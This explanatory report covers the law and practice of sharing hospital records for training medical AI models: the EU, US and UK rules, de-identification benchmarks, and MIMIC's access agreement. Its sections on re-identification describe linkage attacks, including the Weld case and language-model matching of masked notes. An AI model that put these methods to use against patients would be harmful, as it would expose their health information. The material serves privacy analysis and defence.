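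The EU's Court of Justice addressed this on 4 September 2025 in a case about Banco Popular, a failed bank. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that winds up failing banks, dealt with the bank in 2017 and then asked its former shareholders and creditors for comments on compensation. The SRB passed the comments to the consultancy Deloitte under codes that only the SRB could link to names. Several people complained that nobody had told them about the disclosure, according to Kennedys' *What a key CJEU data ruling means for cross-border transfers* (2025). The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, sided with them. A lower EU court annulled the EDPS's decision in 2023, but the Court of Justice set that ruling aside in its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025).

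The Court decided that the comments were about the people who wrote them, because they expressed personal opinions. It also decided that coded data are not automatically personal for everybody, and that it depends on whether the recipient can reasonably identify the person (Inside Privacy, *EU Court of Justice Clarifies the Concept of Personal Data*). Finally, it decided that the duty to inform people of who will receive their data depends on the position of the organisation collecting the data, at the time of collection (Clifford Chance, *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB*, 2025). The SRB therefore had to mention Deloitte even if Deloitte could not have identified anyone.

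The case arose under a separate regulation for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* points out that this regulation shares its definitions with the GDPR, so the ruling also applies under the GDPR. Mondaq's *It's Nothing Personal* calls the ruling a departure from the earlier assumption that data are personal whenever anybody holds the key. That slightly overstates the change, because in *Breyer* (2016), a case about website visitors' IP addresses, the Court had already considered what the particular holder of the data could reasonably do to identify them.

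Under the ruling, the sepsis file might not be personal data in the university's hands, in which case the GDPR would not apply to what the university does with it. The hospital should not count on this, because the university would receive years of laboratory values and doctors' notes, whereas Deloitte received short comments. If some of the 40,000 patients had moved on to the university's own hospital, and it had copied their latest blood results into its records, a simple search for matching values would identify them. If the Munich hospital offered a MIMIC-style download, it would have to consider what thousands of recipients could each find out.

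The ruling does nothing to relieve the hospital itself, which holds the key and so has to complete the rest of the review.

### Lawful basis, health exception, impact assessment and transfer

The GDPR requires a lawful basis for any use of personal data. A public university hospital usually relies on its task in the public interest, and a company on its legitimate interests. Either could ask for consent instead, but would then face the same difficulties as the Canadian stroke registry.

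Using health data also requires an exception, because the GDPR bans it by default. The exceptions include explicit consent, medical care, public health, and scientific research that EU or national law provides for, with safeguards. Because the research exception can depend on national law, it varies by country. Germany's Health Data Use Act of 2024 lets a hospital use its own treatment records for research, but generally does not let it pass personal records to outsiders without consent or another legal permission, so the Munich hospital could train a sepsis model itself much more easily than it could share the data.

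Patients must also be told about the new use. The GDPR has an exemption for research where informing people would take disproportionate effort, but it covers data that came from somewhere other than the patient. The exemption is therefore harder to use for a hospital that collected the data from its own patients.

The hospital next carries out a data protection impact assessment, which the GDPR requires for any large-scale use of health data. It describes what it plans to do, explains why it needs the data, lists the risks to patients and says how it will reduce them. In the Munich file, the free-text notes are an obvious risk, since a journalist might recognise a politician from one unusual remark. The hospital could drop the notes or keep the file on a secure platform. If a high risk remains, the hospital must consult the data-protection authority before it starts.

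The last step concerns recipients outside the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. The European Commission has approved some countries' laws as adequate, and data can go there much as they would within the EEA. The approval for the United States covers only organisations that certify under a special scheme, which most universities cannot join. To send data to those universities, or to any hospital in China, Munich would need standard contract clauses and an assessment of whether the recipient's government could access the data despite the clauses. Canada's approval covers commercial organisations, so a public university in Toronto probably needs the clauses too. Letting a researcher abroad view the records on a screen also counts as a transfer, so this step applies even if the data stay on a secure platform in Munich.

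### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. According to Millendorf, in *The EU Digital Omnibus Regulation*, information would not have been personal for an organisation that could not reasonably identify the person, even if somebody else could or a later recipient might be able to. The Commission presented this as putting the SRB ruling into the statute.

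The part about later recipients matters most for clinical data. Under the Commission's text, the Munich university could have treated the file as non-personal and passed it to a second institution without the GDPR applying to the university's part in the transfer, even if the second institution could recognise patients. Rudl, a journalist at the digital rights site netzpolitik.org, describes the proposal in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) as taking pseudonymised data out of the GDPR. That is too sweeping, since the GDPR would still have applied to the hospital with the key, but it is nearly true for all the recipients.

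EU member states opposed the European Commission's proposed new definition of personal data. A draft of 20 February 2026 from the Cypriot presidency of the Council, where national governments negotiate, dropped it, as IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* reported. The governments agreed on their position on 21 October 2026, which the Council announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). That position keeps the existing definition and adds standards for pseudonymisation, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The EU's data-protection authorities had also objected to the Commission's version, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned that it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

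The Council also wants to let companies train AI on personal data on the basis of legitimate interests, with a right to object, and to add safeguards for using sensitive data in training. This would help a chatbot developer more than a hospital, because the Commission's exception for sensitive data in AI training was mainly for data included unintentionally, and a sepsis model is deliberately trained on health data.

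None of this is law yet. The European Parliament has given the file to two committees jointly (European Parliament, *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*), and Rudl expects Parliament's position in February 2027. The three institutions can negotiate a final text only after that. Until they finish, the Munich lawyer works with the current definition and the SRB ruling.

### The European Health Data Space

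For now, the Munich hospital can refuse to share data even when sharing would be lawful. Regulation (EU) 2025/327, which sets up the European Health Data Space, will remove much of that discretion. The regulation, available on EUR-Lex, requires data holders to make electronic health records, disease registries, biobank data, clinical trial data and other kinds of records available for research and other "secondary use". Individual researchers and companies with fewer than ten staff are exempt from this requirement unless national law includes them.

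The university would no longer negotiate with the hospital. Each member state must set up at least one health data access body, a public authority that decides on applications and issues a data permit. Permitted purposes include official statistics, teaching and scientific research, and the last expressly covers training, testing and evaluating algorithms, including AI systems. The regulation bans using the data for:

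- decisions that harm people on the basis of their health data;
- job offers, insurance terms or loans;
- advertising and marketing;
- developing harmful products, such as tobacco;
- anything that breaches national ethics rules.

In its application, the university names everyone who will see the data, explains what it will do with them and why it needs each kind, and describes its safeguards. The access body must supply anonymous data if they are enough for the project. To train a model on hourly readings to learn the course of sepsis, the university would probably need pseudonymised records and would have to justify the need. Only the access body or a trusted third party may hold the key that links those records to patients.

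The access body has three months to decide, the hospital then has three months to deliver the data, and the access body has two more to prepare it, for a total of eight months. The regulation allows extensions that bring the total to fourteen months, and the last stage can take even longer. This is slow compared with getting access to MIMIC, but it may be faster than negotiating with several European hospitals separately.

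The data go to a secure processing environment, a platform that only the people named in the permit can enter. The platform logs what they do, and the access body checks every download so that no personal data leave. Whether a trained model contains personal data is disputed. A permit lasts up to ten years, and the access body can extend it once for up to ten more. The platform deletes the data within six months of the permit's expiry, but on request the access body may keep the formula that produced the dataset, which would let a later team rebuild it. Users must publish their results within 18 months of finishing. Taking personal data out, trying to re-identify someone or using the data for a banned purpose can bring a fine of up to €20 million or, for a company, 4% of worldwide turnover if that is higher.

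Patients can opt out at any time without giving a reason, and can later reverse that decision. An opt-out does not affect permits already issued, and national law may let public bodies override it for important public-interest research. A data holder that cannot tell which records belong to whom does not have to find out just to apply an opt-out. The Munich hospital could use its list to remove a patient, but a university that has only the codes could not.

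The duties begin in stages. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions on the European Health Data Space* (2026), which is guidance and not binding, gives these dates:

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 26 March 2027 | Rules on governance, including the board of member states that coordinates the scheme |
| 26 March 2029 | Applications for most kinds of data, including hospital records |
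| 26 March 2031 | Applications for the rest, including genetic data, clinical trials and research cohorts |
| 26 March 2035 | Countries outside the EU can join HealthData@EU, the network linking the access bodies |

The Commission is still writing the detailed rules. In 2026 it adopted Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/771 on how the board works. On 1 September it published a draft on the technical workings of HealthData@EU, with comments due by 29 September, according to Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) …/… om HealthData@EU* (2026). The Commission has until 26 March 2027 to settle the application templates and the security requirements for platforms.

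The scheme should make European data easier for Europeans to get, but it may do little for anyone else. According to a briefing by the advocacy group KEI (2026), applicants must be established in the EEA, in a country that has joined HealthData@EU, or in one that the Commission has recognised as offering European applicants equivalent access. The United States may not be recognised, since it has no comparable national scheme and keeps narrowing foreign access to its own data. A team from Toronto or Cleveland may therefore need a European partner to make the application.

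### Where UK law differs

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, so a hospital in Leeds would go through much the same steps as one in Munich. The European Health Data Space does not apply in the UK, and a British team that applies for European data is treated as an applicant from outside the EU. The European Commission has ruled that UK law protects personal data adequately, so the Munich hospital can send personal data to the one in Leeds without standard contractual clauses.

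UK courts can take the SRB ruling into account but do not have to follow it. UK and EU law may differ little on this point, because the ICO already accepts that the same data can be personal for the organisation that holds the key and anonymous for one that has no reasonable way to identify anyone. This does not help NHS England's argument about Foresight, because NHS England was the controller of the records and had coded them itself.

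Two British rules have no close equivalent in the GDPR. Doctors owe patients a common-law duty of confidentiality, separate from data-protection law, so in England and Wales a hospital that wants to give researchers identifiable records without consent also needs approval under section 251 of the NHS Act 2006. Knowingly re-identifying de-identified personal data without the controller's permission is a crime, so a British researcher who does this could be prosecuted as well as sued for breach of contract.

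### The same file under each regime

| Regime | What the hospital must do to share the 40,000 records | What a foreign team checking the result can expect |
|---|---|---|
| HIPAA, de-identified file | Meet one of two de-identification standards. No contract required | HIPAA puts no limit on sending it the file |
| HIPAA, limited data set | Remove 16 kinds of identifier and sign a data use agreement | It can get the file, with real dates, once it signs |
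| Justice Department rule | Check whether the recipient is a covered person, even if the file is de-identified | Toronto may have to promise not to pass the data on commercially. Chengdu risks a refusal |
| NIH ban | Nothing, unless the file is in an NIH controlled-access repository | Toronto can apply. Chengdu cannot |
| GDPR | Find a lawful basis and a health-data exception, inform patients, assess the risks and settle any transfer abroad | It will often need contract clauses, even to view the data remotely. Sending its code to the hospital may be easier |
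| European Health Data Space, from March 2029 | Deliver the data to the access body when it issues a permit | It needs recognition of its country or a European partner, then eight months or more. It works on a secure platform |
| UK law | Follow steps close to the GDPR's and respect medical confidentiality | A team in the EU can receive the data without contract clauses. Teams elsewhere may need them |

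## Removing identifiers and estimating the remaining risk

A hospital can share its records more freely when patients are harder to identify from them. Before a release, its staff therefore have to remove identifying details and estimate the remaining risk that someone could identify a patient.

### HIPAA's two methods

Safe Harbor is a checklist. The hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier that concern the patient or the patient's relatives, employers and household. Most are obvious, such as names, phone numbers, Social Security numbers, fingerprints and full-face photographs. A few need more explanation:

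- The hospital must remove places smaller than a state, but it can keep the first three digits of a ZIP code if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover.
- Only the year of a date can stay, and patients aged 90 or over go into a single group.
- The last item on the list is "any other unique identifying number, characteristic, or code".

The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining details could identify someone. According to HHS, the US health department, a record fails this test if it gives the patient's occupation as former president of the state university or describes a multiple birth that the hospital knows was in the news. A hospital that noticed "retired harbour pilot" in a note might have to delete that too. Knowing about published re-identification studies does not count as actual knowledge, so a hospital can meet the Safe Harbor standard without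 estimating the risk.

The alternative is expert determination, in which someone with suitable statistical training must conclude that the risk of an expected recipient identifying a patient is very small, even with other reasonably available information, and must document the analysis. HHS requires no particular qualification and sets no maximum risk. Ontario's privacy commissioner uses a maximum of 0.09, or about one chance in eleven, according to *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026). To reduce the risk, the expert can delete a column, replace exact ages with five-year bands or alter values slightly at random. The expert can also consider a contract that forbids re-identification. Some experts put an expiry date on their approval because new sources of information keep appearing.

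According to *A survey of automatic de-identification of longitudinal clinical narratives* (2018), Safe Harbor carries less legal risk for the hospital because the law defines it, but three-digit ZIP codes can limit social and public-health research. Someone studying asthma near a motorway, for example, would need an expert to approve the use of smaller areas, probably in exchange for less detail elsewhere in the data. HHS accepts that both methods leave a very small risk of identification.

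### What MIMIC removes and what research loses

MIMIC uses Safe Harbor. Its developers remove identifiers in several steps, and nearly every step makes some kind of research harder.

Each patient in MIMIC has a random number that is the same in the tables, notes and chest X-rays, so researchers can match a patient's X-ray to the discharge summary. But nobody outside the project can use the number to find the patient's records elsewhere, such as a later stay at another hospital. The MIMIC team has to make any such link before it removes the names, as it did with the Massachusetts death registry.

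The developers shift each patient's dates by a different amount, so two patients admitted in the shifted year 2130 were not necessarily admitted in the same real year (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024, *MIMIC-IV*). This rules out research on events that affected several patients at once, such as an infection spreading from bed to bed, an overcrowded ward or a heatwave.

The database assigns each patient a three-year period, from 2008–2010 up to 2020–2022, to show roughly when the care took place. In the MIMIC documentation's example, a patient was 60 in the shifted year 2153 and has the period 2008–2010. This means the patient was 60 in 2008, 2009 or 2010, and an admission in 2154 took place between 2009 and 2011. A developer can therefore train a model on early patients and test it on later ones, though only in three-year blocks.

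*MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* describes a date shift that kept the day of the week and the approximate season. For MIMIC-IV, the developers promise only correct intervals between dates, so the older database is a safer choice for studying weekend admissions or winter flu.

MIMIC-IV lists anyone over 89 in the reference year as 91, so a patient of 90 has the same recorded age as one of 104. (MIMIC-III gave such patients ages of over 300, which distort averages if left uncorrected.) The developers also remove any date of death more than a year after the patient's last discharge. An empty field therefore means that the patient probably survived that year, not that the patient is still alive. MIMIC-IV can support research on one-year survival after sepsis but not on five-year survival after cancer.

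Clinical notes are the hardest part of the data to de-identify. In *MIMIC-IV-Note*, Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2023) describe 331,794 discharge summaries and about 2.3 million radiology reports. They ran a rule-based program and a neural network over the text and removed anything that either one marked. They replaced each removed identifier with three underscores, so a reader cannot always tell whether a gap stood for a surgeon, a city or the date of an earlier operation.

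### How many identifiers the software misses

Recall and precision measure how well a de-identification method works. Recall is the share of identifiers that it finds, and any it misses stay in the notes. Precision is the share of its removals that were identifiers, so a method with low precision also deletes ordinary medical text.

People are not especially good at finding identifiers by hand. *Towards Automatic Generation of Shareable Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Neural Language Models* (2019) cites a test by Neamatullah and colleagues in which 14 clinicians searched 130 notes for identifiers. Their recall ranged from 63% to 94%.

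The MIMIC team reports 99.9% recall for identifiers in radiology reports. It also checked discharge summaries by hand and found no identifiers, but does not say how many it read. If it read 300, for instance, identifiers could still remain in 1% of all the discharge summaries, which is more than 3,000.

Even software with very high recall leaves many identifiers in a collection of this size. If 330,000 notes contained ten identifiers each, software with 99% recall would miss 33,000 of the 3.3 million. If no note had more than one of those left, one note in ten would still contain an identifier. At 99.9% recall, 3,300 would remain. These figures rest on assumptions and are not an estimate of what remains in MIMIC. Ten per note is low for discharge summaries, which have nearly 60 each in the sample described next.

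*A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (Burkin, 2026) reports a test of Burkin's free toolkit, which runs several detectors on each note and removes everything that any of them finds. One detector looks for patterns such as phone numbers, another is a neural network trained on clinical notes, and a third is Gemma 4, a general language model that runs on one graphics card, so no text has to leave the hospital. Burkin chose the settings using half of the patients and reported results for the other half. The test used 1,307 intensive care nursing notes with 889 identifiers, and 494 MIMIC-IV discharge summaries in which Burkin had filled the underscores with 29,023 invented names, dates and places.

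| Method | Nursing notes: recall | Nursing notes: precision | Discharge summaries: recall | Discharge summaries: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns, neural network and language model | 98.9% | 54.3% | 95.3% | 95.9% |
| Patterns and language model | 96.5% | 83.2% | 94.0% | 99.3% |
| deid, an older rule-based program | 97.3% | 72.6% | 92.1% | 95.8% |
| Stanford/Penn neural network | 96.1% | 63.6% | 73.8% | 98.3% |
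| Philter, rule-based | 91.5% | 6.7% | 99.4% | 72.5% |

The full combination missed only 10 of the 889 identifiers in the nursing notes. Nearly half of its removals were wrong, but identifiers are rare in these notes, so it deleted less than 1% of the other text. The older program deid did almost as well, partly because its developers had built it on these notes. The Stanford/Penn network did badly on the discharge summaries because it missed most of the names that had no title or label next to them. Burkin also had the language model check its own list of identifiers, but the model discarded about a quarter of the real ones.

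These results may not carry over to other hospitals. Both sets of notes come from Beth Israel, and the identifiers in them are fake. In the discharge summaries, Burkin could count only the identifiers that MIMIC's own software had removed, so any it missed count as ordinary text.

Careful human labels have the same weakness. In *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI*, Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026) tested systems on 100 notes from the cancer service at Texas Children's Hospital, in which three trained annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers. The best language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found 96% of them. TiDE, Stanford's de-identification system, found 76% without the list of patients' details that it normally uses. The language models also removed 414 items that the annotators had not marked, and the scoring counted these as mistakes. An expert checked 49 of them, and all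 were real identifiers. The team then relabelled the ten notes with the most disagreement, which added 227 identifiers to the original 1,531. The other notes probably have fewer missing labels.

Most of the added labels were for local names, such as "TCH" for the hospital. When the researchers told Sonnet 4.6 to look for local names, it found 48 of the 61 it had missed, but it also removed more ordinary text. The risk from a leftover hospital name depends on the dataset. The hospital that treated MIMIC's patients is publicly known, so its abbreviation reveals nothing new. In a database that pools records from fifty hospitals, a hospital's abbreviation next to a rare childhood cancer could point to one family.

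Software trained at one hospital also tends to do worse at another. In *SHIELD*, Posada, Datta and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network on Stanford notes. It found 79% of the hospital names in a test set from Stanford but only 39% in an older public collection. None of the four large language models they tried found more than 66% of the place names in the Stanford notes. Burkin advises hospitals to measure recall on a sample of their own notes, whichever tool they use.

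Removing too much text also does damage. *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues, 2025) tested several de-identification tools on 204 Canadian letters referring patients to rheumatologists. ClinicalBERT, a neural network for clinical text, found 93% of the identifying words, but four out of five words it removed were not identifying. On MIMIC-III notes, only about one in ten removals was wrong, perhaps because the network's original training data included MIMIC-III. Llama 3.3, a general language model, found 99% of the identifying words in the letters, and 75% of the words it removed were identifying.

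Wrongly deleting a drug name or test result can change what a model learns from a note. Hospitals don't yet have a good automatic way to measure this effect. One method compares the diagnosis codes that software predicts from a note before and after de-identification. Aghakasiri and colleagues found that it misses many important changes, because altering a patient's history or family situation can affect treatment without affecting the codes.

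### Linkage and unique records

Even if the software finds every identifier, someone may still be able to recognise a patient through linkage, which means matching the record to another source that includes the patient's name. According to HHS, this requires a record that stands out from the others, a second source that lists the same details next to a name, and a way to match the two. In its example, someone matches a hospital table to a list of registered voters by age, sex and ZIP code, but the match fails for a patient who is too young to vote.

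Safe Harbor mostly works by making people stand out less. HHS cites estimates that the combination of year of birth, sex and three-digit ZIP code is unique for about 0.04% of US residents, while the combination of full date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code is unique for over 50%.

Medical details can make a record unique even without a birth date or a ZIP code. If a database held 300,000 patients spread evenly over two sexes, 75 ages and 1,000 main diagnoses, each of the 2 × 75 × 1,000 = 150,000 possible combinations would have two patients on average. Adding a field with ten values, such as type of insurance, would make 1.5 million combinations, with an average of 0.2 patients each. If patients fall into the combinations at random, the share who are alone in theirs is about e^(−λ), where λ is the average number of patients per combination. The added field would raise that share from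 14% to 82%.

Real patients are spread unevenly across combinations of age, sex and diagnosis. Many women of 70 have heart failure, but a man of 25 with a rare blood disease is probably unique on those three fields alone. MIMIC also has many more fields per patient, and a few exact laboratory values, with the hours between them, would single out almost anyone.

But a unique record doesn't necessarily identify a patient. No public list gives people's names next to their lactate levels, so a stranger who finds a unique set of blood results has nothing to match it to. A patient who is unique in the database can also share the same characteristics with people outside it. HHS gives the example of a dataset with one 25-year-old man from a region where five such men live. The risk also depends on how much it costs to get a list of names to match against. According to HHS, the voter list is free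 in North Carolina and costs more than $15,000 in Wisconsin.

The risk therefore depends heavily on who has the file. A graduate student in another country would struggle to identify anyone in it. An insurer, or a second hospital as in the Munich example, may have some of the same results under the patient's name. A former colleague may remember who was in intensive care that spring and with what illness.

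An expert can reduce the number of unique records by merging or removing values until every combination is shared by at least *k* people, a standard known as k-anonymity. In an HHS example with four patients, removing sex, shortening ZIP codes and grouping ages into under 30 and over 30 leaves two matching pairs, but it also makes it impossible to compare men with women. This can work for a table with few columns. In a database like MIMIC, the expert would have to remove or generalize nearly all the detail that makes the data useful.

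### Attempts to re-identify patients

The best-known re-identification is from 1997. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student at MIT, obtained hospital records of Massachusetts state employees and bought the voter list for the city of Cambridge. The state had removed the names from the hospital records, but both files included date of birth, sex and ZIP code. Six people on the voter list had the same birth date as the governor, William Weld. Three of them were men, and only one lived in his ZIP code, so Sweeney could pick out his hospital record. Weld had recently collapsed in public, which made the match easier to confirm. Sweeney later estimated that the same three details are enough to identify 87% of people in the United States. *DIRI* (2024) still cites that figure, although HHS says only "over 50%". Today Safe Harbor would require the state to remove both the birth date and the full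 ZIP code. MIMIC's developers also leave out people on a list of those who need enhanced protection, so a patient like Weld might not be in MIMIC.

Later results vary widely with the data and the target. In 2011 Peter Kwok and Deborah Lafky tried to match 15,000 records that met the HIPAA standard to commercial data, and correctly identified two people. Palacios and colleagues cite a much higher match rate in Washington State, where the discharge data had no names or addresses but did include the hospital, the diagnosis and the doctor. News reports were enough to match 35 of 81 named patients (43%) to their records. All 81 had been in the news, so this rate does not apply to ordinary patients, but it suggests that a patient whose car crash was in the local paper is much easier to find than most.

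Language models make it possible to use whole notes for matching. *DIRI* describes a system that tried to identify patients from notes in which existing tools had masked every identifier they could find. It correctly identified 9% of the patients in a database of several thousand, compared with less than 0.1% for random guessing. The system chose from the patients in the database, which a hospital employee might have access to but most outsiders would not. However, language models have improved greatly since the 2024 test.

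Lison and Anderson (2025), in *Protecting De-identified Documents from Search-based Linkage Attacks*, point out that de-identification tools leave distinctive phrases in place, so anyone with access to the original documents may be able to find the source by searching for those phrases. They had a language model rewrite the rare phrases in court cases and Wikipedia biographies, which prevented this kind of match and kept the meaning largely intact. Medical notes would be riskier to rewrite, because a small change of wording can alter a diagnosis.

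Hospitals could run such tests before a release. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* proposes simulating an attack on each document to produce a shortlist of patients that contains the right one with a chosen level of confidence, such as 95%. If the shortlist has only three names, the hospital can withhold the document or remove more information from it. The test can underestimate the risk if a real attacker knows things that the hospital did not consider.

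Experience outside such tests is more reassuring. In June 2026, after fourteen years of access and downloads by tens of thousands of researchers, the Oversight Committee reported that, as far as UK Biobank knows, nobody has identified a participant without that person's cooperation. This is decent evidence that researchers rarely try to identify participants, but weaker evidence of what a determined person could do, because someone who recognised a former spouse in the data would have no reason to report it. UK Biobank also removes rare occupations and free text from what it gives researchers, so its experience is not enough to judge how safe MIMIC's notes are.

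The committee was not satisfied either. It found "a lack of hard evidence and probabilistic rigour" on re-identification, and recommended that UK Biobank commission outside research together with other data holders. It wants the analysis to cover the latest AI models, rare diseases and what participants post on social media. This seems right, because much of what has protected patients so far is probably that searching for them is tedious. An AI agent can read thousands of obituaries and local news stories with little effort, so fourteen uneventful years may be a poor guide to the next few.

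### Differential privacy and synthetic data

Removing identifiers cannot rule out a match with information that nobody thought of. Differential privacy gives a guarantee that holds whatever else the attacker knows. It applies to a procedure that publishes something from a database and has some randomness built in. Take any two databases D and D′ that differ in one patient's record, and any set S of possible results. The procedure M is ε-differentially private if

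P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

Under differential privacy with ε = 0.1, including a given patient can make any result at most about 11% more likely, so the publication reveals almost nothing about that patient. With ε = 10, it can make a result up to about 22,000 times as likely, so the guarantee offers very little protection.

The randomness makes the results less accurate. A hospital publishing the number of patients with a disease can add random noise with an average size of 1/ε. With ε = 0.5, the published number is off by about two on average. An error of two hardly matters in a count of 10,000 sepsis patients, but it makes a count of three patients with a rare disease useless.

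Differential privacy degrades free text far more. Miranda, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private De-identification of Dutch Clinical Notes*, applied two methods that randomly replace words with similar ones to 102 intensive care notes. They trained models on the altered notes to recognise drugs and disorders. The models did poorly at ε of 32 or less and best at around 512. Miranda and colleagues accept that the theoretical guarantee fades above an ε of about 10, so the notes became useful only when the guarantee meant little. In some settings fewer than ten of the labelled links between a drug and a disorder survived, too few to train on. Masking the identifiers with a language model first made the altered notes more useful, and only this combination kept the share of leaked identifiers below 10%.

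Synthetic data are invented records that imitate real ones. Usually a developer trains a generator on real patient records and releases its output. *Towards Automatic Generation of Shareable Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Neural Language Models* explored this for notes, arguing that hospitals almost never share even de-identified data freely. No synthetic record belongs to a real person, so a data holder can share them more freely. But they are not automatically private, because a generator can memorise and repeat parts of its training data. Training it with differential privacy limits this but adds noise.

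Synthetic text can lack rare cases, as Wu and colleagues warn, and it can be too easy to de-identify. Burkin also tested the de-identification tools on 1,051 medical search queries written by a language model. The Stanford/Penn network found 99.7% of the identifiers in the queries, 96.1% in the nursing notes and 73.8% in the discharge summaries. GLiNER, a general-purpose detector, scored 99.2% on the queries and 76.8% on the nursing notes. Testing either tool only on the synthetic queries would have made it look almost perfect.

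The S in SHIELD stands for "synthetic", which can be misleading. Posada and colleagues explain that only the identifiers are invented and that the notes come from real Stanford patients. The risk of linkage is therefore much the same as for other de-identified notes.

Fully synthetic records are most useful for writing and debugging code. A hospital can give outsiders records for a few thousand invented patients in the same format as its own tables, then run their finished program on the real records itself.

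## Releasing data to credentialed users: how MIMIC is shared

Removing identifiers leaves some risk of re-identification, so MIMIC's developers also limit who can access the records. PhysioNet checks each applicant and has them sign an agreement, but nobody reviews the research question. Approved users can copy every file to computers PhysioNet does not control.

### From an account to a download

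To apply for access to MIMIC, a researcher opens a PhysioNet account and applies for credentialing, which means proving who they are and where they work. According to MIMIC's access instructions, students and postdocs must name their supervisor as a reference. Other researchers need a reference only if their organisation's website does not list them. PhysioNet emails the reference, who has to reply. Staff can confirm an applicant's affiliation more easily if the account has a university email address or a link to ORCID, a registry that gives each researcher a permanent number.

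The student also takes "Data or Specimens Only Research", a free online course in research ethics from the American training provider CITI. PhysioNet tells all applicants to register for it as MIT affiliates, even if they work at other universities. According to PhysioNet's *CITI Course Instructions*, applicants must also complete a module on conflicts of interest and upload the full training report instead of the certificate. Training and identity used to be part of one application, but PhysioNet separated them so that an Australian dataset, for example, could require a course on Australian rules, according to *Forthcoming changes to the credentialing process* (2022).

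Once approved, the student signs a data use agreement on each dataset's page, so MIMIC-IV, its clinical notes and its chest X-rays require three signatures. The student can then download the files or, as the MIMIC team recommends, link the PhysioNet account to a cloud account and work in the cloud. For instance, the student could use Google's BigQuery to count the patients with sepsis without copying any tables.

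Downloading has also become easier. According to PhysioNet's *WFDB Python package version 5.0.0* (2026), software for reading bedside signals now fetches a 7.4 MB MIMIC-IV file in 8 requests instead of 229. Also in November 2026, PhysioNet released a tool that downloads a whole dataset with one command and lists the steps users still have to complete.

According to MIMIC's instructions, credentialing takes several business days, but it has sometimes taken much longer. PhysioNet (2020) stopped taking applications for two and a half weeks to clear a backlog, and PhysioNet (2022) warned of waits of up to 45 days. In June 2026, staffing changes caused further "significant delays" of unstated length (PhysioNet, *Delays in reviewing applications for credentialed access*, 2026). Lyrasis, an American non-profit that supports libraries and research organisations, reports that staff typically review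 about 350 applications a week. That is roughly 18,000 a year, so the check on each person is probably brief.

A student in China may be unable to get access to MIMIC. Since July 2025 PhysioNet has blocked "certain controlled-access datasets" for people who connect from, or have an affiliation in, the six countries in the Justice Department's rule. The announcement does not list the datasets, but MIMIC-IV is probably one of them, because it has more than thirty times as many patients as the rule's threshold for health data.

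### What the user gets

MIMIC-IV version 3.1, from October 2024, is still the current release. Of its 364,627 patients, 141,175 visited only the emergency department. According to Johnson and colleagues, 65,366 patients had a total of 94,458 intensive care stays, so fewer than one patient in five has intensive care data.

The other MIMIC datasets use the same date shifts, so an X-ray dated to the second day of a patient's stay was taken on that day. The dataset sizes below come from Brown University's guide to the MIMIC datasets and PhysioNet's catalogue.

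| Part | Contents | Access |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV-Note | 331,794 discharge summaries from 145,915 patients, plus radiology reports | Credentialed |
| MIMIC-IV-ED | 425,087 emergency visits, 2011–2019 | Credentialed |
| MIMIC-CXR | 377,110 chest X-ray images with their reports | Credentialed |
| MIMIC-IV-ECHO | More than 500,000 heart ultrasound files | Credentialed |
| MIMIC-IV-ECG | About 800,000 ECGs from nearly 160,000 patients | Open |

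Combining MIMIC's parts can skew a study because some cover fewer years and patients than others. The chest X-rays include only patients who came through the emergency department, and only from 2011 to 2016, so researchers can't use them to test a pneumonia model on the Covid years.

The developers also withhold some patients' records to use as an internal test set. They removed 15,748 patients from the release in November 2022, but version 2.0, published that June, had included them. Anyone who downloaded it before the removal may still have their records.

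### The ten clauses

The student signs version 1.5.0 of PhysioNet's Credentialed Health Data Use Agreement. It has ten short clauses.

| | The user agrees | What this is meant to prevent | Could anyone detect a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not to try to identify any person or institution | Matching records to news stories or other lists | Hardly ever, unless the user talks about it |
| 2 | To take care not to reveal an identity in a publication | A case description that a family would recognise | Yes, but only after publication |
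| 3 | Not to share access with anyone else | Passing files to a colleague who has not qualified | Only if a copy turns up or someone reports it |
| 4 | To keep the data physically and electronically secure | Theft from a laptop or an unprotected server | Usually only after a leak |
| 5 | To report anything that might identify someone | Leftover names staying in later releases | No, because only the user knows what they saw |
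| 6 | To use the data only for lawful scientific research | Using the records to set insurance prices, for example | Rarely, because internal company work leaves no public trace |
| 7 | To complete the training | Ignorance of the rules | Yes, staff check the report |
| 8 | To state a general purpose when applying | Access with no research reason | Staff can see the statement but not what the user does later |
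| 9 | To share the code behind any results they publish | Results that nobody can rerun | Yes, any reader can look for the code |
| 10 | That either side can end the agreement, but the user's duties continue | Escaping the duties by closing the account | PhysioNet cannot see what a former user does with a copy |

PhysioNet can check what users do before they download the data, and readers can check what they publish, but in between PhysioNet has to trust users to follow the agreement. The agreement specifies no penalty, so the obvious sanction is to end it and cut off further access. It also has no expiry date and doesn't require users to delete the files, whereas UK Biobank's contract requires researchers to delete their copies when a project ends.

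The ban on identifying institutions matters little for MIMIC, because its hospital is publicly known. It matters more for eICU, a credentialed database that covers 208 American hospitals without naming them. The duty to report identifiers is useful even though nobody can enforce it. No hospital could pay staff to read all 331,794 discharge summaries, but thousands of researchers are already reading parts of them, and if one reports a surname, the developers can remove it from the next release.

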